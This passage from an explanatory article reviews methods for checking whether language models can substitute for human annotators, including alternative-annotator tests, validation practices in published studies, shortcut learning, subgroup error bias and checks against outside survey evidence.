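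Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The allowance for experts is generous. Suppose an expert agrees better with the other annotators on 22 percent of the texts, the model agrees better on 10 percent, and they tie on the rest. The model then does at least as well on 78 percent and the expert on 90 percent. This gap of 0.12 is below 0.2, so with 200 texts the model would typically beat this expert in the test. A model that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but it may still be worse than the people it replaces.

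They tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, nearly every model passed on four datasets and none passed on two. The results also varied within datasets. For news summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. For images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features. For chatbots' emotional support of queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities that the annotators had rated.

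The original test requires the same annotators to label all the texts, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Their program draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10 percent, so if the human panel has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha needs to stay above 0.56.

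Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35 percent), and in 95 (47 percent) when each used the best of five prompting techniques. Success depended mainly on the task. A model that would pass with 300 texts often passed with about 100. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level there is hardly any common judgment for the model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass without reflecting the views of a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test within each group.

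### How often do researchers check?

Desai and colleagues reviewed eight journals and found that researchers reported no validation check for eight of 50 tasks. For 28 of the other 42, researchers relied on a single kind of evidence, almost always a comparison with another measurement of the same construct.

The quality of the comparison varied. For six tasks, the researchers did not report how well the human annotators agreed. For eight, they compared the model with a ready-made tool such as LIWC, which counts words in psychological categories, but for six of those they had not checked the tool on their own task. Most researchers used percentage agreement or a correlation, neither of which corrects for chance agreement. One team labelled four concepts in news headlines but validated only the one that mattered most to the paper.

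In one case, people labelled 50 posts out of 68,000. At a base rate of 10 percent, the sample would contain about five true cases, and the margin of error on a recall of 0.80 would be roughly 35 percentage points. The papers date from 2023 to 2025, before the field had settled on any norms, so later work may do better.

### What agreement with people cannot prove

A model that passes all these checks agrees with people on this construct in these texts. Pita argues that this agreement makes the model a reliable coder but doesn't establish that it measures the construct, because it could reach the same labels through a shortcut, a feature of the text that merely tends to accompany the construct.

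In one of his examples, Ashwin and colleagues had four models apply 19 codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the codes, the models' errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics. The errors on low educational ambition were large enough to reverse that code's relationship with the child's sex. This failure is serious, but human labels can expose it. The best model's mean F1 was only 0.41, and comparing errors by subgroup, as in step 8, would have revealed the pattern.

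Human labels can't expose a model's mistake if the annotators also make it. In another study that Pita describes, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction, and the researchers knew which pairs had exchanged contact details afterwards. The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both had treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. This is a single study with weak correlations, and it concerns predicting an event, not applying a codebook. Still, a researcher who had only the human ratings would have taken the shared mistake as evidence that the model worked.

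Pita's remedy is to split the construct into parts. The model judges each part separately, supporting each judgment with a quotation from the text, and a written rule combines the judgments. For an appeal to care, the parts would include whether the text presents someone as suffering, whether the writer treats the suffering as morally important, and whether the case is really about fairness or loyalty. The researcher can then see which part went wrong. A model could still judge each part by a shortcut, so the parts need human labels too.

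Evidence from outside the text is a stronger check where it exists. For the consultation on AI regulation, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina compared the model's scores with the same organisations' survey answers. The scores were almost perfectly repeatable but barely matched the answers. They also used the survey to test whether the model distinguished related constructs. Its score for concern about rights had a correlation of 0.18 with the survey question on rights and 0.16 with the question on explainability. These correlations are statistically indistinguishable with 348 submissions, so the score may reflect a general tendency to raise concerns about AI.

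Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, because organisations may shape their survey answers too. The right outside evidence depends on the research question. Survey answers are a sensible check on a measure of private concern, but careful human readings of the same submissions would be more useful for checking a measure of how organisations present themselves in public.
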